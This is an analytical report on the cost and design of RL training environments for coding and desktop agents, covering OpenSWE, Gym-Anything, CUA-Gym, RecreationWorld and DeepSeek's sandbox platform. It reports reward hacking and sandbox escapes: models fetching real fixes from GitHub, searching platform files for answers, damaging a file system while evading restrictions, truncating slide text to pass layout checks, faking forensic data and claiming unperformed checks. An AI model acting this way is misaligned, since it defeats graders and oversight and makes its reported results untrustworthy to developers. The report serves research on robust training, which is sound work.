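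pymethods2test was the best source of RL tasks but ranked 85th of the 95 sources for SFT, so a copier who chose RL tasks by how well they work for imitation would have rejected it. Recordings of a teacher writing a 20-line function probably contain little about finding a fault in a large codebase. RL, however, can use any task on which some attempts pass and others fail, and the model's average reward on these tasks stayed near one half for most of the run.

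The run used little compute but was unstable. It took 46 hours on 24 A100 chips, or about 1,100 GPU-hours, and involved roughly 24,600 scored attempts. Late in training, the reward collapsed from about 0.51 to 0.13 as the model wrote longer and longer reasoning and ran out of time on about 80% of attempts. The researchers used a version saved before the collapse.

Generating good tasks automatically also took some effort. In the project's first attempt at RL, OpenThoughts had GPT-5 Mini write 10,000 command-line tasks with tests, then removed those on which GPT-5-Codex scored zero. Only about 700 were left, and training on them raised the model's score by 1 or 2 points. Closed models therefore helped the project write and check tasks, even though they made poor teachers.

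### The distance to frontier agents

These models remain far behind the best agents. Codesota's *SageAgent / GPT-5.3-Codex* lists a system built on GPT-5.3-Codex at 78.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in April 2026. That is three times OpenThinkerAgent-32B's score, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The comparison isn't exact because the system used its own harness, but that is unlikely to explain a 52-point gap. Large open-weight models fall in between, with GLM-5 scoring 46.1% and Kimi K2.5 scoring 40.1% in Raoof and colleagues' tests.

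The students' small size is only part of the reason. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer open-weight model, averaged 57.8% on the seven benchmarks without any of the project's training. That is 35 points above Qwen3-32B, which gained only 22 points from training on the project's 100,000 trajectories. Even the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 averaged 42.7%, close to the project's 32B model. Raoof and colleagues kept the older base to keep their experiments comparable, and they leave open how much their data would improve a newer one.

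OpenThoughts-Agent also ran RL only at 8 billion parameters and SFT on at most 100,000 trajectories. Teachers could rank differently with a larger student, which might learn from Codex's shorter or less explicit trajectories.

The result for simple RL tasks is the hardest to extend to frontier models. An 8B model still has to learn basic habits, such as finishing before the time limit, and it can evidently learn them from short programming problems. A frontier model would solve nearly all such problems on every attempt and learn almost nothing from them, so a leading lab has to find or build harder tasks.

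## OpenSWE and the cost of building coding environments

A laboratory looking for coding tasks can start with public code. A programmer who fixes a bug in an open-source project usually submits the change as a pull request, which the maintainers merge if they approve it. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) explains why a merged pull request contains most of a training task: the linked bug report can serve as the instruction, the code change as a reference solution, and the accompanying tests as the basis of a grader. Vendors charge for this kind of expert work, but anyone can copy millions of examples from GitHub. There is no comparable public archive of office work, such as expense reports, with tests attached.

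The pull request doesn't include a working environment. The tests run only with the versions of the programming language and libraries that the project used at the time, and some of those versions are no longer online. People used to install much of this software by hand. Coding agents can now do it, so most of the cost of a coding environment comes from running a model.

### The OpenSWE pipeline

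In March 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutes released OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 Python environments, along with the code that built them. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process and, unusually, reports its cost.

1. **Selection.** The researchers gathered pull requests from Python repositories with at least five stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). They kept those that had a linked bug report and changed more than the tests.
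2. **Exploration.** An agent reads the project's instructions, dependency lists and test settings to find out what to install and how to run the tests.
3. **Installation.** Another agent writes a Dockerfile, the recipe for building a sandbox. It starts from ready-made images for each Python version and copies the code from a local store, because downloads had often failed during trial builds.
4. **Test script.** A third agent writes a script that runs only the tests relevant to the bug. It can add tests of its own where the original ones leave gaps.
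5. **Validation.** The pipeline runs the script on the broken code, where it must fail, and on the repaired code, where it must pass.
6. **Diagnosis.** A fourth agent reads the logs. If the build failed, it tells the responsible agent what to change, or gives up if the dependencies conflict beyond repair. If the build passed, it checks that the script really ran the tests.
7. **Difficulty filtering.** GLM-4.7 attempts each task four times, and the researchers keep the tasks it solves once or twice.

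The building agents all ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. They worked through 572,114 pull requests on 64 machines in about two weeks, and roughly one pull request in 13 became an environment. About 9,000 environments, a fifth of the total, passed the difficulty filter. GLM-4.7's successful attempts at those tasks provided about 13,000 trajectories for training.

Fine-tuning on the trajectories brought Qwen2.5-32B to 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen2.5-72B to 66.0%. The same procedure with SWE-rebench, an earlier public collection, gave 50.2% and 63.4%. OpenSWE has more than twice as many environments, so quantity may explain part of its lead. Combining the two collections raised the 72B model's score to 68.0% but slightly lowered the 32B model's.

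These results show that OpenSWE is a good source of trajectories. They provide little evidence about its value for RL, because GLM-4.7 attempted the tasks and the graders only separated its successes from its failures.

### The price of a usable environment

Building the OpenSWE environments cost about $891,000, or $19.66 per environment. GPU time accounted for $865,000. Storage, networking and the 64 machines that built and tested the sandboxes cost the remaining $26,000, or 57 cents per environment. At $2 per GPU-hour, $865,000 would rent about 1,800 GPUs for ten days.

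Sampling and curation cost another $576,000, mostly for GLM-4.7's attempts. The cost of an environment therefore depends on what one counts.

| What the figure includes | Total cost | Environments | Cost per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, all environments | $891,000 | 45,320 | $19.66 |
| Construction, survivors of the filter | $891,000 | 9,000 | $99 |
| Construction and curation, survivors of the filter | $1,467,000 | 9,000 | $163 |

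The last figure is slightly too high, because the curation budget also covered attempts at about 18,800 SWE-rebench tasks. If OpenSWE's share was proportional to its size, each surviving environment cost about $144. None of the figures includes the researchers' salaries.

Even $163 is less than the $200 to $2,000 that vendors usually charge per task, but a vendor's task should be better because vendors test for cheating and can match the difficulty to the buyer's model. Fu and colleagues call their 9,000 environments "quality guaranteed" based only on checks by agents and GLM-4.7's success rate. The fixes have also been public for years, so a model may reproduce a memorized fix instead of working it out, as GPT-5.2 did with the Django repair.

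On the other hand, some of the 36,000 environments that the filter rejected may suit a weaker model.

Anyone can download OpenSWE, so the next developer to copy these capabilities would not have to pay to build the environments. It would still have to find out which tasks suit its own model. If GLM-4.7 made four attempts per task in total, each attempt cost about $2.25. At that rate, making four attempts at each of the 45,320 tasks would cost about $410,000, or less with a smaller model.

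### Collections at other developers

Several Chinese laboratories have used pull requests in the same way, some on a much larger scale.

| Collection | Size | Languages | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's, for GLM-5 | Over 10,000 environments | 9 | Public bug reports and fixes |
| OpenSWE | 45,320 environments | Python only | Public bug reports and fixes |
| SWE-Universe, from Alibaba's Qwen team | 807,693 environments | All the major ones | Mostly public bug reports and fixes |
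| Synthetic tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next | About 800,000 tasks | More than 9 | New bugs inserted into existing code |

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the cheaper method that produced the synthetic tasks. The team took repositories that already had working sandboxes, many of them from open datasets such as SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, and used models and fixed rules to introduce bugs. They kept a bug only if the existing tests failed with it and passed once it was undone. One sandbox can serve many such tasks, but an invented bug may be less realistic than one a programmer made by accident. The team used both kinds of task, and the resulting open-weight model solved about 71% of SWE-bench Verified.

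For SWE-Universe, Chen and colleagues collected 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and narrowed them to about a million promising candidates before building any environments. About three quarters of the builds succeeded. At OpenSWE's cost of $19.66 per environment, the collection would have cost about $16 million, but the Qwen team trained its own smaller model to build the environments and probably paid much less.

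The collection also gives direct evidence that graders built by agents can support RL. Training on its tasks raised Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, from about 32% to 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug repair in nine languages. The 42% is the peak of the training curve, so it may slightly overstate the gain. The experiment didn't compare the collection with a smaller one, so it can't show how many environments the gain required.

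The Qwen team also had its older model Qwen3-Coder-480B attempt the tasks, and kept 500,000 successful trajectories. Training another model on these raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 50.3% to over 61%. A laboratory with enough environments can therefore produce trajectories without buying them from a leading one.

MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of collecting 13 million exchanges with Claude, also has its own pipeline for building coding environments, so it did not rely solely on any Claude outputs it collected. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes agents that turn GitHub pull requests into sandboxes in several programming languages, with tests that supply the reward.

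### Graders that accept bad work

OpenSWE's validation step, or something close to it, is standard in these pipelines. It shows that a script fails the broken code and passes one known repair, but it can't show that the script would accept every good repair or reject every bad one.

In the crudest failure, the script never runs the program. The building agent needs a script that fails before the repair and passes after it, and a script that only searches the source code for the repaired line meets that requirement. Any patch containing that line would pass, even if the program crashed. A similar fault can arise by accident. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a pipeline that checks only exit codes, the numbers that commands return to signal success or failure, can accept environments that never run the intended tests.

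In SWE-Universe, the model that runs the building agent also inspects each script the agent submits, and the agent has to start again if the script is a fake. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a script that passed the basic check for 85.0% of the 320 pull requests in a test set, but the rate fell to 77.8% once the inspection had excluded fakes. In OpenSWE, the diagnosis agent does this inspection, looking for scripts that simply report success.

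Real tests can also be too weak. Fu and colleagues give an example where the fix requested in a bug report is to check a commit's full identifying code, but a patch that checks only the first seven characters passes the test.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such faults are in SWE-Gym, an older collection of 2,438 tasks. The researchers had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt tasks already cleared of one other fault, and found that 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two AI models rejected it and a script showed that it broke something that previously worked. The true share is probably higher, since this rule misses incomplete fixes.

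*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak test rewards the same wrong program every time, so the error never averages out. In this respect, a weak test is worse than an unreliable one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can learn to trigger make its progress stall or collapse.

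However, Zhang and colleagues found no detectable change in a model's scores on new tasks after adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches. Wrong patches may do less harm in this setting than people fear, or catching a quarter of them may not have been enough to matter.

### Graders that reject good work

The same audit found that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. In a task from DVC, a tool for managing data, the test relies on a private method that the bug report never mentions. The standard check misses this fault because it tries only the original programmer's fix, which passes that programmer's own tests.

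These faults also distort difficulty ratings, because many tasks that look hard are just broken. In Zhang and colleagues' training sample, 74% of the tasks the model never solved had a test of this kind, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. In one case, adding a single sentence to the bug report raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves cause the damage, because the model learns to favor correct patches that happen to match the test over correct patches that don't. Such tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts from which the model learned. Discarding the tasks that the model never solves does not fix this problem. Those tasks waste computing time but teach the model nothing wrong, because every attempt gets the same score.

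The researchers trained the same model separately on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Over three runs each, the model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Replacing only the tasks that were never solved gave no such gain.

The 55% figure may be too high. AI models made the judgments, and when two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect tests, they both agreed with the verdict on only 33. But even a much lower figure would matter for OpenSWE, whose difficulty filter is similar to the one that failed here. If a fifth of its 9,000 surviving ones reject correct fixes, the cost of each sound environment rises from $163 to about $204, which is within the market range.

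Other pipelines try to address this fault in different ways. Zhipu added missing requirements to the task descriptions for GLM-5 so that a correct solution would pass the tests. The Qwen team has an agent judge each task's quality, but the agent was only 79% accurate on examples that people had labelled. The SWE-Gym audit was more thorough, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to write alternative fixes and then running the tests on them. Both are closed models from leading laboratories, but any customer can pay to use them for this, just as some of Anthropic's rivals allegedly used Claude to build graders.

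### Answers left in the environment

A model can also pass by looking up the real fix in later commits left in the repository. Developers now routinely delete that history, and Fu and colleagues also threw out every trajectory in which the model tried to download updates with `git pull`.

This was not enough for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Late in RL, the model learned to reconnect its copy of the repository to GitHub, or to download a fresh one. The team could not cut off the internet, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, it blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a download tool. The team then read trajectories and found that the cheating had effectively stopped. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* notes that new ways of cheating appeared as the model became more capable. An environment that is safe for training a weak model may therefore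 need more work before it is safe for training a stronger one.

### Who gains from better builders

Better coding models make environments cheaper for everyone, but a follower doesn't need the best model to benefit. The Qwen team's custom builder succeeded on 78.4% of the 320 test pull requests, two more than Claude Opus 4.5 (77.8%). It activates 3 billion parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which built OpenSWE, activates 37 billion. If GPU costs fell in proportion to active parameters and the two models wrote similar amounts of text, the GPU cost of a Python environment would drop from $19 to less than $2.

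StepFun, another Chinese laboratory, has published an environment builder that anyone can use. In *DOCKSMITH*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of agents setting up sandboxes. Its success rate on a benchmark of sandbox setup doubled from 19.5% to 39.7%, slightly above DeepSeek-V3.1 (37.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (35.5%). Today's best closed models would probably do better than those 2025 models, but StepFun has already used DockSmith to build over 30,000 environments in more than 20 languages. Adding the same records to ordinary coding data also improved a model's scores on bug repair and command-line tasks by about 2 to 3 points, so a laboratory that builds environments also gets useful training data.

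The software around the model also affects how many environments it can build. With the same models, the specialised system *EnvAgent* (2026) built an average of 43.5 of 54 environments, while the general coding tools Codex and Claude Code built 23.5.

A large existing collection may make the next environment easier to build, which could favour whoever is ahead. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) describes a system that looks for an earlier environment from the same repository and adapts it instead of starting from scratch. Reuse had a negligible benefit with one task per repository, but with ten it cut the average building time from 71 minutes to 39 and raised the share of working environments from 40.5% to 59.0%. A leader with a large private collection would benefit most, but followers can start from public collections such as OpenSWE.

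Private code could give its owners a more durable advantage. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang et al., 2026) undoes old fixes in the current version of a program, so that many tasks can share one up-to-date environment. This cut setup time by 58% and storage by 71% but total spending by only 11%, which fits OpenSWE's finding that storage and machines are a small part of the bill. The Microsoft team then made 1,000 tasks from 11 private industrial repositories. The best of the four models tested solved only 14.6% of a 500-task sample within three attempts. No model can have memorised the solutions to such tasks from the public internet. Leading laboratories can make them from their own or their partners' code, but so can large software companies that are behind in AI, such as Alibaba.

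Cheaper environments for ordinary public bug fixes probably help followers more than leaders, because a leader's model may already solve most of these tasks on every attempt.

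## Gym-Anything, RecreationWorld and environments for desktop software

Office work lacks the ready-made tests that help keep coding environments cheap, and the software involved may be proprietary. Several projects in 2026 still tried to automate building office and desktop environments. They were better at copying software than at grading work that depends on judgement.

### Turning software into environments

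*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) uses AI agents to build environments. Each environment consists of a configuration file and three scripts. The first script installs the program, the second loads realistic data and the third prepares the starting state of one task. All tasks in the same program share the first two.

An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 wrote the scripts, launched the software and collected screenshots and logs as evidence that it worked. On its own, this agent often stopped early, used placeholder data or claimed to have checked things it had not. A second agent therefore compared the evidence with a checklist and returned a list of faults to fix. When the second agent ran on a different model from the first, it found about two more faults per environment, mostly minor.

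The Claude agent then wrote roughly five tasks for each program and tested them. Gemini 3 Pro used these as examples to write 75 more per program without running the software, which was much cheaper. A model that reads images removed tasks whose opening screen didn't match the instruction, leaving 12,103 tasks in 200 programs. In a trial on ten programs, 88.9% of the tasks written from examples started correctly, compared with 55.2% of those written without them. Nobody checked every task by solving it, so some may be impossible.

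The 200 programs serve all 22 major groups of civilian occupations in US statistics, but Aggarwal and colleagues chose only from programs that were free, ran without an online account, had a graphical interface and needed no special hardware. About 3,400 of the roughly 16,600 programs they catalogued met these criteria, and they replaced the rest with the closest usable alternative. It is unclear how well skill with a free substitute carries over to the commercial product. A copier who wants the product itself may have to build a replica or buy one from a vendor.

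### Checklists built from hidden answers

The setup scripts often contain the answer to a task. In one task, the agent must find an operator's total flight time in October 2023. The script that filled the database created two matching flights, of 45 and 90 minutes, so the correct answer is 135 minutes. A judging model receives this answer with the agent's screenshots and marks each item on a weighted checklist.

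A second checklist looks for shortcuts and reduces the score to zero if it finds one. In one case, an agent invented the file fingerprints in a forensic report instead of copying them from the program. The checklist flagged 21 high-scoring attempts out of about 3,000 total, and 15 of the flags were correct.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared three kinds of grader with human verdicts on 60 attempts. A judge with a checklist agreed with the human verdicts 93.3% of the time, and a judge without one agreed 81.7% of the time. Scripts written by a model agreed only 43.3% of the time, mainly because they misread the file formats.

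The 93.3% figure may not hold in RL, because the agent in this comparison had not trained against the judge. RL would reinforce any behaviour the judge wrongly accepted.

The project used its tasks only for imitation learning. Kimi K2.5 attempted them and produced about 2,000 successful trajectories, roughly one for every five tasks. Fine-tuning on these raised a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass rate from 1.6% to 4.4%, slightly above the 3.9% of a model twice its size that had not been fine-tuned. As in OpenThoughts-Agent, a weaker model was the better teacher. In a test on four programs, Kimi K2.5 scored 39.8 and its student 25.3, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 53.5 and its student 19.3. Kimi's visible reasoning may be the cause here too.

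The skill transferred only partly between programs. Students trained on a quarter or half of the programs got 65–87% of the full improvement on those programs, but only 22–27% on the others. The project didn't test larger models, which may well generalise better. If they don't, a laboratory would need environments for nearly every program it cares about, and broad coverage would be an advantage.

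### Grading scripts that work

Scripts seem to have done poorly because of how the model wrote them. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used scripts much more successfully by testing each one before accepting it. One agent prepares two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one with the task completed. Another agent writes the grader without seeing the first agent's code, because an agent that does both jobs tends to write a grader that checks for its own steps. The grader must then reject the starting state and accept the completed one, much as a coding test must fail before a repair and pass after it. A vote by language models and trial attempts by a stronger model remove more bad tasks.

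This produced 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications, which agents also built. Real websites require logins, limit traffic and can't be reset between attempts.

Wang and colleagues used 10,858 of the tasks for RL. The larger of their two Qwen3.5 models improved from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (72.9%). It gained only 2 points on WebArena, a browser benchmark. To prepare for RL, the researchers collected 3,578 successful trajectories from Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, for fine-tuning.

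The number of tasks in such a collection can overstate how many are useful for training. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes another automated pipeline, which produced over 24,000 tasks with working graders but only about 3,000 that its developers call high-quality RL tasks.

### Rebuilding a running program

Alibaba's *RecreationWorld* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a running open-source application and the task of writing a new program that behaves the same way. This avoids having to define good office work. The agent can click through the original but, except on the web, isn't supposed to see its code.

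Hidden tests then perform the same actions in the rebuilt program as in the original. Some read text and button states through the interface that screen readers use, while others have a model judge screenshots. Nobody has to write a specification, because the original supplies the correct behaviour. One rebuilt photo-collage program launched properly and could look right at first, but after the user rotated a photo and chose Undo, the arrangement returned to normal while the photo stayed rotated.

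The teacher was Qwen3.8-Max, one of Alibaba's own models, so the project did not need trajectories from an American lab. The researchers kept the attempts that scored well on the tests, 7,000 from each of five platforms (Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web), and fine-tuned two other Qwen models on all 35,000.

Both models improved on five outside benchmarks, three for coding and two for computer use, by up to 17.9 points, so the training apparently taught more than how to rebuild applications. But the models attempted each task only once per checkpoint, and the gains are relative to the first checkpoint measured in each run. The study also didn't test training on 35,000 trajectories of another kind from the same teacher, Qwen3.8-Max, so imitating it on ordinary tasks might have helped as much. Bai and colleagues call the evidence exploratory. They did not use the tests as rewards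 in RL, so their results don't show whether the tests would withstand that use.

The attempts cost much more to run than the tests. In a side experiment on Windows applications, Claude Opus 4.8 cost an estimated $90.50 per attempt, or $41.58 when it could combine many clicks into one script. At those rates, 35,000 attempts would cost $1.5 million to $3.2 million, not counting rejected attempts. Alibaba presumably paid less to run its own model.

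The environments also need strong isolation. On the project's benchmark, agents repeatedly tried to reach the internet or protected folders, where they might have found the original software's code. The researchers used file permissions and, on most platforms, network blocks to stop them.

### Grading slides by their layout

Zhipu's training of GLM-5 to make presentations shows how far a program can go in grading something that people judge by eye. The model writes each slide in HTML, the language of web pages, and the grader examines it at three levels:

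- the code, including positions, spacing, colours and fonts
- the rendered slide, including the actual width, height and position of each element
- visual patterns, such as unusual areas of empty space.

The model found ways to satisfy the second level without making better slides. It cut off text that was too long for its box, and it manipulated the spacing to get acceptable measurements. Zhipu changed the renderer to close these loopholes.

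The share of slides with the intended 16:9 shape rose from 40% to 92%. In a comparison by human raters, GLM-5 had an overall win rate of 67.5% against GLM-4.5. GLM-5 is newer and differs in many other ways, so its advantage can't all be due to the layout rewards. Those rewards also don't check whether a slide's figures are right or its argument makes sense. Zhipu used human-written examples and other graders for the model's general writing.

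### One expense report

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, includes an expense-report task that needs more than one kind of grading. An employee wants reimbursement for a conference trip and a talk at Stanford. According to *CUAWright* (2026), the agent must find the receipts in a mailbox, compare them with bank records and file the claim in a web application, following a written guideline and an earlier report. One agent submitted the claim at step 492, with five expense lines, three attachments and an approver, and scored 0.76 out of 1.

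A program can check most of a report like this if the designer decides the facts first. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) uses this approach for office tasks in 318 occupations. Its pipeline defines the state of a business, then generates the files that an employee would find. The agent has to reconstruct that state from the files. For every graded figure, either code must be able to derive it from an authoritative file or a record must link it to a real document.

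The guideline in the OSWorld task requires the employee to verify all charges against bank records. A correct final report doesn't prove that the agent did so, since it could have copied the amounts from the receipts. A designer could make one bank charge differ from its receipt, so that an agent that skips the check reports a wrong amount.

| Part of the report | How to grade it |
|---|---|
| Amounts, currency, cost centre, approver and attachments | A program compares them with the known facts |
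| Bank check before submission | A program can detect a planted discrepancy |
| Explanation of an unusual charge | A judging model reads it against a rubric |
| Splitting the trip between two budgets, or allowing an exception | Someone who knows the company must write the rule first |

Programs can also inspect how an agent made a document. *Verify by Doing* (2026) includes checks for GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. One check looks for a real pivot table in a spreadsheet's internal structure, so an agent can't pass it by just typing in the totals.

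Faults in the copied software can still mislead an agent. In the OSWorld task, the review page sorted dates as text, so it showed the trip running from 2 December to 21 November. The agent in *CUAWright* recognised this as a display fault and left the claim unchanged. An agent that tried to correct the dates could have made a valid claim incorrect.

The last row of the table takes the most work to fill in. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) has 100 tasks in which agents act as finance, legal or procurement specialists and approve or reject requests. A program can grade these decisions because the benchmark's developers first turned a company policy into explicit rules. In a real workplace, some of those rules may exist only as habits in the finance department, so no model could recover them from the software.

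### Work that still lacks a cheap grader

**Writing and analysis that depend on judgement.** One task in *JobBench* (2026) asks for a reporter's pitch on lead in Connecticut's drinking water. A program can check the figures, but the memo must also draw a meaningful parallel with the earlier crisis in Newark. For this, graders use rubrics, which are cheap to write but easy to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as

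J = r_true + B + ε

where J is the judge's score, r_true is the real quality, B is the judge's bias and ε is random error. As with weak coding tests, the consistent error does the most harm. If a judge favours long answers, flattery or answers that vouch for their own correctness, RL can raise the score by producing more of those.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that rubric scores during training diverged from a separate measure of quality that was not used in training. It proposes leaving out some criteria at random so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. Having a model write the rubric may make the problem worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of poor answers that earned full marks under such rubrics.

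About four fifths of the programs in Gym-Anything's catalogue failed its requirements, which leaves a gap for work in software that nobody can freely run. Imitation web applications can fill some of this gap, as CUA-Gym's did, but they can't easily reproduce the behaviour of specialised hardware. The gap matters more because skills learned in one program transfer weakly to others.

RecreationWorld's benchmark excludes applications whose main functions need a login or a remote service, and Bai and colleagues list changing outside conditions and real users among the things it doesn't cover. A test can confirm that an agent sent a supplier the right email, but someone outside the sandbox decides whether to lower the price. A simulated supplier would need its own judge.

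## DeepSeek Elastic Compute and the infrastructure for running environments

A laboratory with enough tasks and graders still needs somewhere to run them. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek runs its sandboxes. A single job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once. Each sandbox is idle most of the time between the model's commands, but the platform can't shut it down because later commands depend on the files the agent has edited and the programs it has installed. Half of the containers last more than 17 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours.

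DeepSeek also routinely interrupts training jobs to give their GPUs to other work, so it needs a way to continue unfinished rollouts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the company's V4 models, explains that restarting these rollouts from the beginning would distort the training. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the model would see too many of them and learn to write less. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the model generates it and resumes from the last one saved.

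### Four kinds of sandbox

| Kind | How it works | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Function call | A waiting container runs one short job and is then cleaned for the next | Programming puzzles, compiling code, testing GPU programs |
| Container | An isolated space that shares the operating system's core, the kernel, with its neighbours | Repairing code, general tool use |
| MicroVM | A small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel | Security tasks, computer use |
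| Full virtual machine | A complete simulated computer | Android, programs that need graphics |

Sandboxes with stronger isolation use more memory and usually start more slowly, so DeepSeek uses them only for tasks that need them. Other developers have reached similar designs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that moved some tasks to microVMs after its lighter sandboxes caused subtle Linux faults.

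### One rollout through the platform

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model on the repair to Django's login function. The training software requests a container and specifies its memory, processor limit and network access. The platform picks a few suitable servers at random and chooses the least busy one, which can reject the request if it is too full.

That server assembles the environment from layers. The bottom layer holds the operating system and Python, the next holds Django from before the repair, and another holds the agent's tools. In one week the platform served 11,266 different bottom layers and 102,171 task layers for containers alone. Because the layers are separate, DeepSeek can update a tool once instead of rebuilding every environment that contains it.

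The platform fetches file contents from shared storage when a program first reads them, so the server doesn't have to download the whole image before starting. Average image sizes for five programming languages ranged from 4 to 12 GB, but sandboxes read only 4% to 13% of the data. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten servers, this method finished the work in about 35 minutes, while downloading every image in full first took over an hour.

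The model runs on GPUs elsewhere and sends its commands to the container. The harness used to run inside the GPU job, so an interruption destroyed it, and DeepSeek had to recover its progress from a log of past commands. Since V4.1, the harness has run on the sandbox platform too. If the scheduler takes the GPUs away halfway through the Django repair, the platform freezes the sandbox, saves its state and frees its memory. The next command resumes it. Once the model submits its patch, the tests run, the score goes back to the training job and the platform deletes the sandbox.

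### The cost of a production unit

DeepSeek runs several copies of this system. One production unit has about 160 servers with 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory. It handles about 3 million sandboxes a day, an average of 35 new ones per second, but the peak rate exceeds 5,000 per second. It has held more than 380,000 sandboxes at once.

The unit can hold so many sandboxes because together they can request far more processor capacity and memory than it has. The sample request in the DSec report is for up to four cores and 4 GB of memory. If all 380,000 sandboxes used that much, they would need 50 times the unit's cores and six times its memory. In practice, about 90% of sandboxes use at most 5% of the processor capacity they request. MicroVMs on the same server can also share one copy of the files they all read, which cut peak memory use by 40% in a test.

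DeepSeek gives no prices, so the following estimate rests on assumed ones.

| Equipment | Assumed price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 160 servers | $40,000–$100,000 each | $6.4–16 million |
| 30 storage servers | $50,000–$100,000 each | $1.5–3 million |
| The whole unit | | $8–19 million |
| 10,000 GPUs for a large training run | $40,000 each, with their servers and networking | $400 million |

On these assumptions, the unit costs 2% to 5% as much as the GPUs. For a run on 2,000 GPUs, the figure would be 10% to 24%, but a run of that size would be unlikely to need a whole unit. The storage figure is probably too high for one unit, since several units share the storage. The estimate excludes electricity, buildings and salaries.

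A copier could manage with much less infrastructure. Training on 10,000 tasks, using each task five times as Mechanize assumed, and making 64 attempts each time would take 3.2 million rollouts. One unit starts about that many sandboxes in a day. A tenth of a unit, or 16 servers costing $0.6 million to $1.6 million, could run them in about 11 days if the tasks were similar to DeepSeek's and the copier spread them out. Even at the low end of vendor prices, the tasks would cost more than these servers.

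In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Amazon's own sandbox service, which created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 coding-agent training runs in two weeks of October. For three of the four groups of runs, they put the cost of the sandboxes at 1.7% to 4.0% of the cost of the GPUs, at list prices for rented machines. Amazon kept the cost this low without packing sandboxes as densely as DeepSeek does. It reserves the full memory and processor capacity for every sandbox, although a sample of them used only about 10% of the processor capacity and 2% of the memory.

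### Agents that look for the answers

DeepSeek's agents sometimes passed tasks by finding the answer instead of working it out. They searched inside the sandbox for solutions left in the platform's files and communication channels, and outside it for programs that already did what the task required. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking the final output is not a reliable way to tell whether an agent solved a task as intended.

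They responded by restricting which files and channels an agent can reach and giving each task its own list of permitted network services. One agent then tried to get around the file restrictions and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. Other agents caused harm by accident. An ordinary file search triggered a bug that crashed a server's kernel, and another command wrote tens of gigabytes of useless output to storage.

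DeepSeek does not report how often any of this happened or how much the restrictions reduced it. The examples show that the infrastructure is part of the grader, since a correct test still gives the wrong reward if the sandbox lets the agent look up the solution. DeepSeek says it keeps strengthening the restrictions as its models change.

### What a competitor gains from the publications

A competitor can copy much of the design. DeepSeek has published the code for its shared file system and some storage components. One important change to Docker, the standard container software, took only 30 lines. Moonshot has built its own large sandbox system for its Kimi models. The DSec report mentions no release of the remaining software, but a good engineering team could probably write a smaller version from the description.

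DeepSeek says much less about what runs in the sandboxes. *DeepSeek-V4* does not list the agentic tasks, their sources or their graders, and the two paragraphs on training data that Raoof and colleagues noted concern pretraining. The report does explain the training methods used after pretraining. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agentic work, each with SFT followed by RL. A single model then makes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists assign to them. For work that is hard to check, the model being trained also acts as the judge, scoring attempts against rubrics.

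The platform's statistics give a rough idea of the size of the missing training collection. Besides the 102,171 task layers for containers, the platform served 53,590 for microVMs in the same week, for a total more than three times the number of environments in OpenSWE. Some layers were for testing models, and a layer may not correspond to one training task, so the size of the training collection could be quite different from this total. DeepSeek has agents build environments on the same platform, under internal rules and quality checks that it hasn't published.

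Operating experience is harder to get from a design paper, and it can matter a lot. Yan and colleagues sent 10,000 simultaneous requests to agent-sandbox, an open-source alternative to Sandman. With its default settings, it delivered 1,124 working sandboxes. After they made it send requests at a steady pace and retry failures, it delivered all 10,000.

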